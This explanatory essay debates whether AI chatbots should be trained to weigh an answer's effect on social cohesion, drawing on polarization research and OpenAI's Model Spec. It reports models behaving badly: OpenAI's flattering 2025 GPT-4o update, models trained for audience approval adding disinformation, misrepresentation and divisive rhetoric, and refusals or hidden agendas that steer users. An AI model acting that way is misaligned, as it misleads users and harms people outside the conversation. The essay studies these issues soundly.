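# Should AI Systems Be Trained to Weigh the Effects of Their Answers on Social Cohesion?

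## What it would mean to weigh social cohesion

Companies that build AI chatbots train them to give answers that are accurate and that help the person asking. An answer can also affect people who never see the conversation, because a user who comes away angrier at immigrants, or at people who distrust immigrants, takes that anger into dealings with others. Some researchers want developers to consider such effects deliberately. *The Generative Identity Initiative* (Tran, 2024), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked how chatbots might affect social cohesion and set out a research agenda for limiting the harm. *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* (Davies, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers should anticipate the social effects of their models throughout design and release. A more specific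 proposal is to train chatbots to give each answer's likely effect on social cohesion some importance of its own, called the *cohesion weight*, alongside accuracy and helpfulness.

Suppose a user asks, "Do immigrants commit more crime than people born here?" The accurate answer depends on the country, the period and the measure. For the United States, *Law-Abiding Immigrants* (Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues, 2024) found that immigrants today are 60 percent less likely to be incarcerated than the US-born, and 30 percent less likely than US-born whites. In a 2023 version of the study, Abramitzky and colleagues reported that immigrants had higher incarceration rates than US-born white men before 1870, similar rates from 1880 to 1950 and lower rates since 1960, with large differences between countries of origin. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, instead measured the share of people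 born in 1990 who had been incarcerated by age 33, and found 11 percent for native-born Americans and 3 percent for immigrants. Its researchers granted that deportation may explain some of the difference, according to Davis Vanguard's *Immigrants in the US Have Lower Incarceration Risk, Study Finds* (2025). All of these figures measure incarceration, which depends on police and courts as well as on the crimes people commit.

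Results may differ in other countries. *SafeSearch* (2025), a test of AI systems that search the web, includes an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 said research on refugees had found no increase in crime in Turkey and small, delayed increases in Germany. GPT-5 wrote this summary during a test that used unreliable web pages, so it is useful only as a pointer to the underlying studies. It also covers only refugees, not all immigrants. Still, an honest reply to the user has to be roughly this specific, naming the country, group and measure for each claim. Any such reply may please one group of readers and anger another.

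### Social cohesion and how researchers measure it

Social cohesion is the trust, sense of belonging and willingness to cooperate among a society's members and groups. Definitions differ in their details, but according to *Social Cohesion* (2023), an encyclopedia entry that reviews them, they usually combine positive social relations and a sense of belonging with an orientation towards the common good.

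Nobody can observe cohesion directly, so researchers assemble it from survey answers. Australia has one of the longer records. O'Donnell, Falkiner and Szachna (2025), in *Mapping Social Cohesion 2025*, surveyed more than 8,000 adults on five subjects:

- belonging, including pride in the national way of life
- worth, meaning emotional and material wellbeing
- social inclusion and justice, which covers economic fairness and trust in government
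- participation in politics and community groups
- acceptance and rejection, which covers attitudes to diversity and experience of discrimination

The survey has repeated a set of questions since 2007 and combines the answers into an index, with the 2007 level set at 100. The index stood at 78 in 2025. Because it includes people's finances, a rise in rents can lower it regardless of what chatbots say. The survey method also affects the results, since people reported less cohesion when they filled in the survey online than when they spoke to an interviewer by telephone.

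### Two kinds of polarization

Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and subtract the rating of the other party from the rating of the respondent's own. Tyler and Iyengar (2023), in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*, put this gap at 24 degrees in 1980 and 51 in 2020, using the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. On the University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes* page, which uses the same survey, warmth towards the other party fell from 48.0 in 1978 to 20.6 in 2024, while warmth towards one's own party barely changed (70.7 to 70.1).

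Part of that drop comes from the survey's move online, where people give harsher ratings. Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) looks at the interviews alone and still finds a large change, with the other party's rating falling from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. The meaning of these ratings is less certain. Fiorina's *What About Affective Polarization?* (2024) objects that a low rating may express disagreement with a party's policies as much as feelings about its supporters, and that respondents often have prominent politicians in mind, not their neighbors. The Polarization Research Lab lists other measures researchers use, such as asking respondents whether the other side is honest or selfish and how much they trust it.

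Issue polarization is how far apart people's opinions on policy are. The obvious way to measure it is to compare the average Democrat with the average Republican, but this has a flaw. If a conservative Democrat starts calling himself a Republican and changes none of his opinions, the party averages move apart although no one's views have moved. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, avoided the problem by ignoring party labels. They took answers to 14 policy questions and had an algorithm divide the respondents into two clusters of like-minded people. With each question on a scale from 0 to 1, and with *aⱼ* and *bⱼ* as the two clusters' average answers to question *j*, their main measure is

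separation = (|*a₁* − *b₁*| + … + |*a₁₄* − *b₁₄*|) / 14

In the United States this rose from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, with nearly all of the increase between 2008 and 2020. Most of it came from the left-leaning cluster moving further left, according to the University of Cambridge's *Political division in the US surged from 2008 onwards*.

The American record shows that one kind of polarization can change without the other. The distance on issues hardly changed from 1988 to 2008, but Fiorina shows that ratings of the other party fell steadily from the late 1980s. Two neighbors can want the same immigration policy while each thinks the other's party is full of liars, and friends can disagree about immigration for thirty years. The two kinds are still linked. Bankert and Zingher (2026) found that the strength of people's ideology and issue opinions helps predict which committed partisans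 become most hostile to the other party.

A national cohesion score can stay flat while political groups diverge. *Mapping Social Cohesion 2026* (O'Donnell, Falkiner and Prentice, 2026) recorded an index of 78 for Australia for the fourth year running. In the same survey, 62 percent of Labor voters trusted the federal government at least most of the time, compared with 8 percent of those who would vote for One Nation, a right-wing populist party. The share of Australians who agreed that immigrants improve society had fallen from 85 percent in 2023 to 70 percent.

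A developer who wanted a model to "support cohesion" would first have to decide which of these quantities to support. A blunt, accurate answer to the crime question might bring two users' beliefs about crime closer together but leave each more contemptuous of the other's party. A gentle answer might make them less contemptuous but move their beliefs further apart. Reducing affective polarization seems the more defensible goal. In *Calling Out Polarization*, Silk (2025) argues that polarization harms democracy when people dismiss and demonize their opponents, and treats criticism of rival policies as a necessary part of democratic debate. To train a model to reduce issue polarization, a developer would have to choose whose policy opinions the model should change.

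### How a value gets into a model

Developers increasingly train their models from a written description of how the models should behave. A published description, such as OpenAI's, is called a model specification; others stay inside the company. The document has no effect until training turns it into scores. Commonly, the model writes several answers to the same question, and human raters or another AI model grade them against the written principles. The developer uses those grades to train a reward model, a separate model that scores new answers. During reinforcement learning, the main model then produces many answers, and the training procedure gradually adjusts it to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. After training, the developer, or a company that builds a product on the model, can still add standing instructions, which the model receives before every conversation.

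A cohesion weight could be a principle in the specification, a criterion for the graders, or a line in the standing instructions. In training, a grader comparing two accurate answers to the crime question would give a higher score to the one less likely to leave readers distrusting each other.

She might find that hard to judge. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other, such as completing a task as told and giving sound business advice. When they put the requests to twelve leading models, the models' behavior diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases. The researchers also had three AI models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published specification. Any two of the judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time, often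 because they interpreted the same principle differently. Zhang and colleagues did not test a principle about cohesion, but "protect trust between groups" seems unlikely to be easier to apply than the principles they did test. Using human graders would not remove the difficulty, since, as Davies and colleagues point out, raters' "human values" differ between individuals and cultures.

### Four ways an answer could change

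The mildest change is to adjust the tone of an answer while leaving every fact in place. If a user asked about immigrants and crime, the model could give the American figures plainly, without sneering at people who worry about crime or hinting that immigrants are dangerous.

Weighing social cohesion could also change the order and emphasis of an answer. The model could open with the finding that immigrants in the United States go to prison less often than the US-born, and mention how the rate varies by country of origin only in the last line. Someone who reads the whole answer gets the same information in either order, but many readers stop after the first paragraph and would miss the variation.

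The model could also add context that the user didn't ask for, such as that most people in both groups never go to prison. In the Cato Institute's cohort, 89 percent of the native-born and 97 percent of the immigrants had not been incarcerated by age 33. Some users will find this context useful, and others will feel lectured.

Lastly, the model could omit the differences between countries of origin, or refuse to discuss immigrants and crime. Omission risks *misleading by selection*, which means creating a false belief by choosing which true statements to include. A refusal creates no false belief about crime, but the user learns nothing and may well wonder why the model refused.

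A single yes or no to "should models weigh cohesion?" is not much use, because the four differ so much in what the user loses. For example, a person could welcome a model adjusting its tone for the sake of cohesion but object to it leaving out facts.

### Incitement, truthfulness and helpfulness

Rules against incitement, which already restrict what chatbots will write, are easy to confuse with weighing social cohesion. These rules apply to material that urges hatred or violence against a group, such as a leaflet calling for attacks on immigrants. The user with the crime question did not ask for such material. A developer can enforce strict rules on incitement and still give cohesion no weight in ordinary answers.

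Truthfulness limits what a model may assert, but it doesn't settle which of several true answers the model should give. Whether the model is weighing social cohesion depends more on why it includes a sentence than on what the sentence says. A careful answer should include the caveat about deportation because the American figures may mislead without it. If the model included the same caveat only to placate readers who distrust immigrants, it would be weighing social cohesion.

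Helpfulness concerns the person asking. If a student writing an essay on crime needs to know how crime rates differ by immigrants' country of origin, a helpful model provides the figures. A model that also weighed social cohesion would consider the effects on other people, here the immigrants the essay describes and the classmates who will hear it read out. The most helpful answer is often also good for cohesion. For example, Tran worries about chatbots that validate a user's every thought, which may be bad for both the user and society.

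Weighing social cohesion changes nothing when the answer that is best for the user is also best for cohesion. It would break ties between equally accurate and useful answers, and few people would object to that. The serious disagreement is about cases where a model would give a less useful or less complete answer for the sake of relations between people outside the conversation.

### Three positions

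Supporters of weighing social cohesion think developers should train models to consider how an answer is likely to affect trust and hostility between groups, and to adjust the answer accordingly. Opponents think a model should give the user the most accurate and useful answer it can, and leave the social consequences to readers. Others take a middle position and ask for *even-handedness*, which means giving opposed political views the same quality of treatment, whatever effect this has on opinion.

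## The case for weighing social effects

Supporters of weighing social cohesion make four main arguments, and a person can accept any one of them without the others. Answers can harm people who took no part in the conversation. A single model advises so many people that a small slant has large effects. Training already shapes how models affect society, whether or not anyone plans it. Social media companies overlooked similar effects until their businesses depended on those effects.

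### Costs that fall on other people

Economists call a cost an *externality* when it falls on someone outside the transaction that caused it. For example, a steel mill produces more smoke when it doesn't have to pay for the harm to its neighbors. Supporters see the same problem in chatbot training. Users rate the answers they get, but those answers can also affect the people they later argue with or vote against, who have no part in the rating.

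A cohesion weight would work like a tax on the smoke. With *w* as the weight, a grader would score each answer as

score = value to the user − *w* × cost to other people

Suppose one answer to the question about immigrants and crime is worth 8 points to the user but does 3 points of damage to relations between immigrants and their neighbors. Another is worth 7 points and does no damage. If *w*, the weight given to social damage, is 0, training favors the first answer. If *w* is 0.5, the first answer scores 6.5, and training favors the second. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real ones.

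The best evidence of such harms comes from personal quarrels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports an experiment on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. In the experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed people's conduct about as often as commercial models do, and the other did so less often. People who talked to the more flattering version came away 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality. A developer who trained on those ratings would make the model more flattering, which would be worse for the other person in the quarrel.

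The effects were larger in a companion experiment in which 804 people responded to written scenarios. Both experiments recorded people's stated intentions immediately after they read or chatted, and these may differ from what people did a week later.

Developers can represent people outside the conversation in training, at least roughly. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues had a model list the people a user's question affects. When a researcher asked whether to let AI write his conference reviews, for example, the model listed the papers' authors, the conference official in charge and the researcher's partner. The model then wrote several answers and, playing the user and each affected person, accepted or vetoed each answer on that person's behalf. Training favored answers that everyone accepted over answers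 that anyone vetoed.

The training worked fairly well. In conflicts where an online crowd had judged the user to be in the wrong, the share of answers that sided with the user fell from 75.0 to 34.1 percent. The researchers also gave the models the same quarrel twice, once as told by each party. The models cleared both parties 62.9 percent of the time before training and 26.6 percent afterwards.

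The obvious objection is that a quarrel involves a few people, while immigration policy involves everyone. If every group in a country could veto an answer about crime, a voter who wants fewer immigrants could block the low incarceration figures for immigrants, and an immigrant could block the figures for the worst-off countries of origin, leaving nothing definite in the answer. Supporters can reply that the simulated people in this method don't veto facts and judge only whether an answer's endorsement or criticism of the user is acceptable to them. A cohesion weight could have the same limit, so that outsiders could object to a sneering tone but not to statistics. That seems a good defense of changing an answer's tone, but it doesn't support leaving facts out.

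### One adviser for millions

Suppose 10,000 people each ask a different human adviser about immigration. Every adviser pushes opinion by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, in a random direction and independently of the others. Most of the pushes cancel out, and the average push is typically about

10 / √10,000 = 0.1 point

Suppose all 10,000 people ask the same chatbot, and it leans 2 points in one direction. Each of them gets more balanced advice than a typical human adviser would give. But because all the advice leans the same way, the biases don't cancel out, and the whole group moves by 2 points, 20 times as far. So a model can be more balanced than the advisers it replaces and still have a larger effect on public opinion.

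The figure of 0.1 depends on the advisers being independent, and real advisers are not. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make this point about hiring, where critics fear the consequences of every firm using one algorithm. Human recruiters share errors too, such as overrating attractive candidates. The same correction applies to the advisers. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two advisers' leans, the typical average push becomes

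10 × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / 10,000)

When *ρ* is only 0.04, this comes to 2 points, the same as for the chatbot. Advisers who grew up in the same culture and watch the same news could easily be that similar.

Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm may be easier to check, because hiring outcomes then trace back to one ranking. The same is plausibly true of chatbots. A researcher can put the crime question to a model a thousand times in an afternoon, and a developer who finds a lean can correct it for every user at once, which nobody could do with 10,000 separate people.

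Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, accept that voters have always shared sources, but think chatbots differ from newspapers and television in two ways. People use them all day, for work and private decisions as well as news. The conversations are also private, so rival outlets can't publicly correct a false claim as they can when a newspaper prints one. The privacy matters less if outsiders can test the model themselves, but the argument about wide use is harder to rebut. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from its own experience, writing that with "so many people depending on a single system for guidance" it had a responsibility to adjust.

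It is less clear what a developer should adjust. The scale argument shows that the developer's choices matter a great deal, but it gives no particular reason to add a cohesion weight. A developer could fix a 2-point lean by removing it, which is what people who ask for even-handedness want. A cohesion weight would instead add another shared influence on every answer, and if the developer misjudged what helps cohesion, everyone would get the same mistake.

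It also assumes that everyone uses one model, or several that lean the same way. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how that could change. In an earlier experiment that the paper draws on, Grok attracted more Republicans than Democrats, Claude did the reverse, and 71 percent of participants returned to a model they had preferred before. Törnberg and colleagues then trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90 percent Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90 percent Republican. On survey questions that divide the parties and were not used in training, the copies chose different answers 12 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the model family.

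Such a split would leave a country's average opinion unchanged. But if one party's model leans 2 points left and the other's 2 points right, the parties end up 4 points further apart. The 90–10 audiences were deliberately extreme, and real companies can mix feedback from all their users. In a small test with one model, drawing all the feedback from the general population cut the disagreement between the copies from 31.9 to 3.8 percent.

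### Harm from many acceptable answers

Some risks appear only when people use a great many AI answers at once. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the example of public comments on a proposed regulation. It isn't wrong for a citizen to ask a chatbot for help writing a comment, or for the chatbot to help. But a million well-written comments can swamp the agency that has to read them, and the agency may respond by making it harder for anyone to comment.

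Public debate could suffer in a similar way. If a model always opens its answer to the crime question with the same accurate statistic, each answer may be fine, but the journalists, teachers and politicians who rely on it may all come to frame the subject identically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of AI coding assistants, found that programmers who used them converged on common defaults in the choices they left to the model, though their overall approaches to a problem stayed varied. How far this carries over to political opinions is unknown.

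Supporters cite such cases to show that developers can't judge a model one answer at a time. But their own proposal has the same problem, because a cohesion weight is a score for a single answer. A grader who compares two replies to the crime question can't see what happens when ten million people read the preferred one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues themselves think that changes to individual models won't be enough. They recommend testing how AI use affects diversity of opinion and polarization across simulated populations, and want public institutions to run several models side by side. A developer could use the test results to decide how a model should answer in general, as one way to weigh social effects without asking a grader to guess at them.

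### Training already has social effects

Supporters of a cohesion weight argue that developers cannot avoid affecting society, though opponents often write as if they could. In *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* (2025), the peacebuilder Lena Slachmuijlder relays the computer scientist Jonathan Stray's argument that a model could avoid ever changing anyone's beliefs only by lying or withholding evidence. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) also cites a series of earlier studies that found consistent social and political leanings in language models.

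Developers can also cause social effects by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and went along with their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that something was off, but the company released the update because its standard test results looked good and the users who tried it liked it.

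The most detailed experiment on this subject concerns competition. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience and measured what else changed. They used three tasks:

- In sales, the model wrote a pitch for an electronics product, working from its Amazon description.
- In elections, it wrote a campaign statement from a congressional candidate's biography.
- On social media, it wrote a post about a news article.

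Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. For each item, GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different life stories. As each person, it wrote some thoughts about two competing messages and picked one.

El and Zou compared two ways of training a model on the audience's responses. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they trained the model only on the message that most of the audience preferred. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict what each audience member had thought. They applied both methods to two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then used GPT-4o to compare the models' messages with the source material and flag harmful content.

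Both methods made the models more persuasive, and text feedback usually did slightly better. The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50 percent would mean no improvement. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Harmful content | Before | After |
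|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| | | | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| | | | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
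| | | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Harmful content rose in nine of the ten comparisons, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a protective watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, while the news article reported at least 78. Before training, a model in the election task called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", and after training it wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

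Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The largest was a 189 percent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from under 2 percent of posts to under 5 percent. In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

Some of the harms depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and education instead of life story. Populist rhetoric again rose, by 19 percent on average, and misrepresentation in sales by 18 percent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The rise in divisive political language was therefore among the more reliable results, and it is the most directly relevant to cohesion. El and Zou grant that populism can express real public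 feeling, so some voters would not count it as a harm.

A simulated audience may also be easier to fool than a real one, since real people sometimes know the facts. El and Zou checked this only for sales and did not test the campaign statements on voters. People preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, which is close to the simulated result but shows only that the persuasion works on real people.

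An opponent of a cohesion weight can accept all of this and conclude instead that, if training for approval makes models flatter and deceive, developers should stop training for approval. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update and added sycophancy tests to its release process without needing a theory of social cohesion. A rule against false statements would likewise have caught the silicone case and the two extra deaths.

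Such a rule would probably have allowed the line about the "radical progressive left", because that line is hard to check as a fact. Supporters can cite this as an effect that accuracy alone doesn't prevent. They can add that even a perfectly accurate model has to put something first when it answers the crime question, and that whoever trains the model influences that choice. The choice will have social effects whether or not the developer considers them, so developers should find out what their models do to public debate. Whether they should then steer that debate is a separate question, and people who want only even-handedness would say no.

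### The precedent of social media

*Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* (Brady and Finkel, 2026), an opinion article by two polarization researchers, describes how an earlier technology, social media, came to encourage outrage. In 2009 Facebook began to replace its chronological feed with one that ranked posts by popularity, and Twitter and YouTube did much the same. The companies sold advertising, so they wanted people to spend more time on their sites. Posts that expressed moral outrage held attention, so the ranking systems showed them to more people. Users who got likes for outrage then learned to post more of it.

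Brady and Finkel fear that advertising will push chatbots the same way. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $100 million. The company says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel worry about a less direct effect, which is that a company that earns more when users stay longer will tend, over many design decisions, to build a chatbot that agrees with its users.

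Researchers disagree about how much damage the ranking of posts did. Americans' ratings of the other party were falling from the late 1980s, two decades before Facebook changed its feed, so ranking can't have started the decline. Americans moved apart on policy mostly between 2008 and 2020, which is more consistent with ranking being a cause, but many other things happened in those years. Experiments that change what people see in their feeds have given mixed results. It is easier to show that ranking by engagement spreads divisive posts than that those posts made the country more divided.

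The comparison with chatbots is also imperfect. A person who complains to a chatbot about immigrants has no audience and gets no likes, so half of the process Brady and Finkel describe is missing. Some commentators expect chatbots to do the opposite of social media and draw people towards expert opinion. Brady and Finkel reply that the encouraging studies used chatbots researchers had built to challenge people's beliefs, and that a company that profits from engagement would have little reason to offer such chatbots.

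Misleading content may be harder to challenge when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from a feed. In her study of chatbots and cohesion, Tran contrasts content "curated for you" with content "created for you". A feed selects from posts that other people can also see, so the targets of a misleading campaign can discover it together and complain. A chatbot writes something new for one reader, so if it misleads her, she may never meet anyone who read the same thing.

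Even if social media did less harm than its critics think, the companies made their decisions without knowing what the effects would be, and researchers still disagree about those effects more than fifteen years later. Supporters see this as reason enough to study chatbots before businesses come to depend on a particular design.

### What supporters want developers to do

Tran sets out 27 items for research and reform. Twelve concern laws and companies, and the rest cover technical changes to chatbots and ways of studying how people use them. Some adapt measures from gambling regulation, such as age limits, "cooling off" periods and outside audits, to chatbots that people use as companions. Under others, the US Food and Drug Administration would consider how people actually use a chatbot. The agency's authority over medical devices currently depends on the use the maker intends, so medical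 rules do not cover a chatbot sold for friendship, even if many users treat it as a therapist.

Tran wants company managers to stop tying bonuses and promotions to measures like screen time. She recommends workshops in which engineers imagine their product's effects five to ten years ahead and then write specific responsibilities into their team's goals. Researchers have run more than 50 such workshops at Google. Tran also calls for long-term studies of chatbot users, and for "data trusts" that would let researchers study conversations while protecting people's privacy.

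The agenda came out of discussions among invited experts, and Tran presents it as a set of hypotheses to investigate. She acknowledges the conflict at the center of the debate, between helping a user and avoiding harm to others, which can arise when someone wants support in a family dispute. She warns against "undue paternalism" in settling such conflicts, and she doesn't propose a number for *w*.

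Slachmuijlder, who advises the peacebuilding organization Search for Common Ground, gives more direct guidance on what a model should write. In her view, mediators in violent conflicts can rarely be neutral, and many aim instead for *multi-partiality*, which means engaging every side fairly without treating all sides as morally equal. She would like AI to do the same. Asked whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, a model could give a verdict, say only that the matter is complicated, or lay out the arguments on each side. Stray's approach, which she discusses with approval, favors the third. She accepts that this may change a user's mind and doesn't think that alone amounts to manipulation.

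On the crime question, a multi-partial answer would take seriously both a resident who is afraid of crime and an immigrant who is tired of suspicion. It would give each of them the incarceration figures and explain the figures' limits. It would not treat a call to drive immigrants out of town as just another point of view. This is harder than soothing everyone, and it avoids the worst way of weighing cohesion, in which the model hides whatever might upset people.

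It requires someone to decide which positions are morally unequal, and people whose positions are judged worse may trust the model less. Mediation also depends on conditions that a chatbot lacks. A mediator usually hears from both parties, who have agreed to take part, while a chatbot hears from one person, who may have wanted only the figures.

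## The case against: user autonomy and paternalism

Opponents of training models to weigh social cohesion think a model should answer the user's question and leave the direction of society to people, who can argue, organize and vote. Someone who asks whether immigrants commit more crime may be a student, a frightened resident or an immigrant preparing for an argument at work, and all of them want to know the answer. Likewise, a good reference librarian who is asked for crime statistics finds the best ones she can, without first considering whether they will make the reader kinder to his neighbors.

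The view makes two claims. The first is that adults are entitled to form their own opinions, and a model that selects information based on what they will conclude takes away some of that freedom. The second is that nobody chose AI companies to decide how the groups in a country should feel about each other. A person could doubt that chatbots threaten anyone's freedom and still not want a company to make that decision.

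### A goal for the company, not the model

OpenAI is a useful example because it has published its reasons and began closer to the opposite view. It released the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024. One of the draft's three guiding principles was that models should benefit humanity, taking into account the good and harm their responses might do (SiliconANGLE, 2024). A grader who applied that principle to the crime question could reasonably have considered how each answer would affect immigrants.

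In the edition dated October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) instead told models to consider the company's goal of benefiting humanity when interpreting their instructions, but never to act directly on that goal unless instructed to. It also barred them from adopting goals beyond their instructions, such as enforcing morality.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the company, whose goal is to benefit humanity, doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If OpenAI trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers a *chain of command*, in which a few fixed rules from OpenAI come first, then instructions from the companies that build products on the model, then instructions from users. The model follows this order even when some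 people dislike the result.

OpenAI argues that even a very intelligent model couldn't work out for itself what is good for society, because intelligence can't settle how to trade one value against another. Intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, it says, where everyone agrees on what counts as success. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would make every contested decision itself, and the public would have no written rules for those decisions to criticize. A rule to "be good for social cohesion" would have the same problem.

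The remark about adjudicating morality concerns only which instructions a model obeys, whereas weighing social cohesion would mostly affect how a model chooses between two accurate answers to the same instruction. A model could obey every user and still always put the most reassuring figure first. OpenAI addressed this in the 2025 edition under the heading "Don't have an agenda". It wrote that the purpose of an AI assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", and that models must not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Steering includes concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasizing some views and refusing to discuss controversial topics.

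It makes little difference to the user whether a cohesion weight is the developer's agenda or the model's own, though a developer could use the distinction as a loophole. OpenAI has also promised never to use standing instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity, which rules out one way of introducing such a weight.

A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated October 29, 2026, announced a rewritten edition built on five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds the two editions' philosophy much the same. He quotes a new warning that a model replaces people's judgment with its own, and risks "paternalism or worse", if it decides in private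 what a person "really" wants or "what future society should choose". OpenAI also dropped a section that told models to love humanity, which would at least have given them a reason to think about the people their answers affect. Mowshowitz regrets its removal.

The new edition also offers some encouragement to supporters of a cohesion weight. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. More hostility towards immigrants is arguably a foreseeable consequence of a careless answer about crime. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, so it probably doesn't intend this reading, but it is unclear how far concern for other people extends. Mowshowitz complains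 that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Real conversations may also differ from what the document describes, since OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow it, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

### The crime question under OpenAI's rules

One example in the 2025 edition resembles the question about immigrants and crime. A user asks for scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, by students' ethnicity and parents' education. OpenAI's approved answer gives the averages, including 1228 for Asian students and 1083 for white students, and adds that the differences reflect a mixture of causes, such as family income and access to good schools. OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation, with the comment "Unwilling to discuss facts".

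If a model treated the crime question the same way, it would give the American incarceration rates, say how they vary by country of origin, and briefly explain what they leave out. It could not refuse to answer or omit the variation. It also could not bury the variation in the last line for the sake of good relations, because that would be selective emphasis. It could add context that helps the user understand the figures, and it would still use a calm tone, because OpenAI tells models to avoid subjective terms on sensitive subjects. Many supporters of a cohesion weight would be content with this answer, even though the model was not pursuing a social goal.

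It is hard to rule out a social purpose for the note about the SAT. OpenAI may have wanted it because bare averages lead people to false conclusions about ability, or because they encourage contempt for low-scoring groups, and the wording would be the same either way. One way to find out is to check whether a model also includes caveats that inflame, such as the one that deportation may lower immigrants' incarceration figures. A model trained only for accuracy would mention this as readily as it mentions poverty in the SAT answer, while one trained to weigh cohesion would have a reason to leave it out.

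### Where OpenAI limits social harm

OpenAI does restrict some uses of its models that would damage society. Its red-line principles, which cover every use of its models, prohibit using them for large-scale manipulation or exclusion, undermining human autonomy, or "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 edition left these principles unchanged.

A narrower rule in the 2025 edition forbids the model from helping people manipulate the political views of particular individuals or demographic groups. The model should refuse to write a letter that exploits a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use young Britons' economic worries to stir them up against the government. It may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the speech addresses a general audience.

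These rules are constraints, and they work differently from a cohesion weight. Under a constraint, the model rules out certain answers and then chooses whichever of the rest is best for the user:

best answer = the permitted answer with the highest value to the user

A cohesion weight instead lowers the score of every answer that harms social cohesion, even slightly. In the earlier example with invented scores, a model under constraints chooses the answer worth 8 points to the user, despite its social damage, unless it breaks a rule. Constraints are also easier to check. Anyone who reads the letter about the neighbor can see that it exploits his insecurities, without predicting how well the town will get along next year.

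But someone has to choose the constraints, and the choice depends on a view of what is good for society. OpenAI decided that civic participation deserves protection and that tailored persuasion is worse than persuasion aimed at a general audience. It also lets its models say outright that slavery and genocide are wrong. When it told models not to avoid controversial topics, OpenAI argued that such avoidance, "if repeated at scale, may shut out some viewpoints from public life". In making that argument, OpenAI judged the combined effect of many answers on public debate, which is what supporters of weighing cohesion want developers to consider.

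So OpenAI already decides some moral questions. It can defend a more modest position, that a company should do this as little as possible, in published rules, and only where agreement is wide. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from a similar idea, that no single institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. Agreement about cohesion tends to disappear when people discuss what it requires of an answer about immigration, even though almost everyone likes the idea of neighbors who trust each other.

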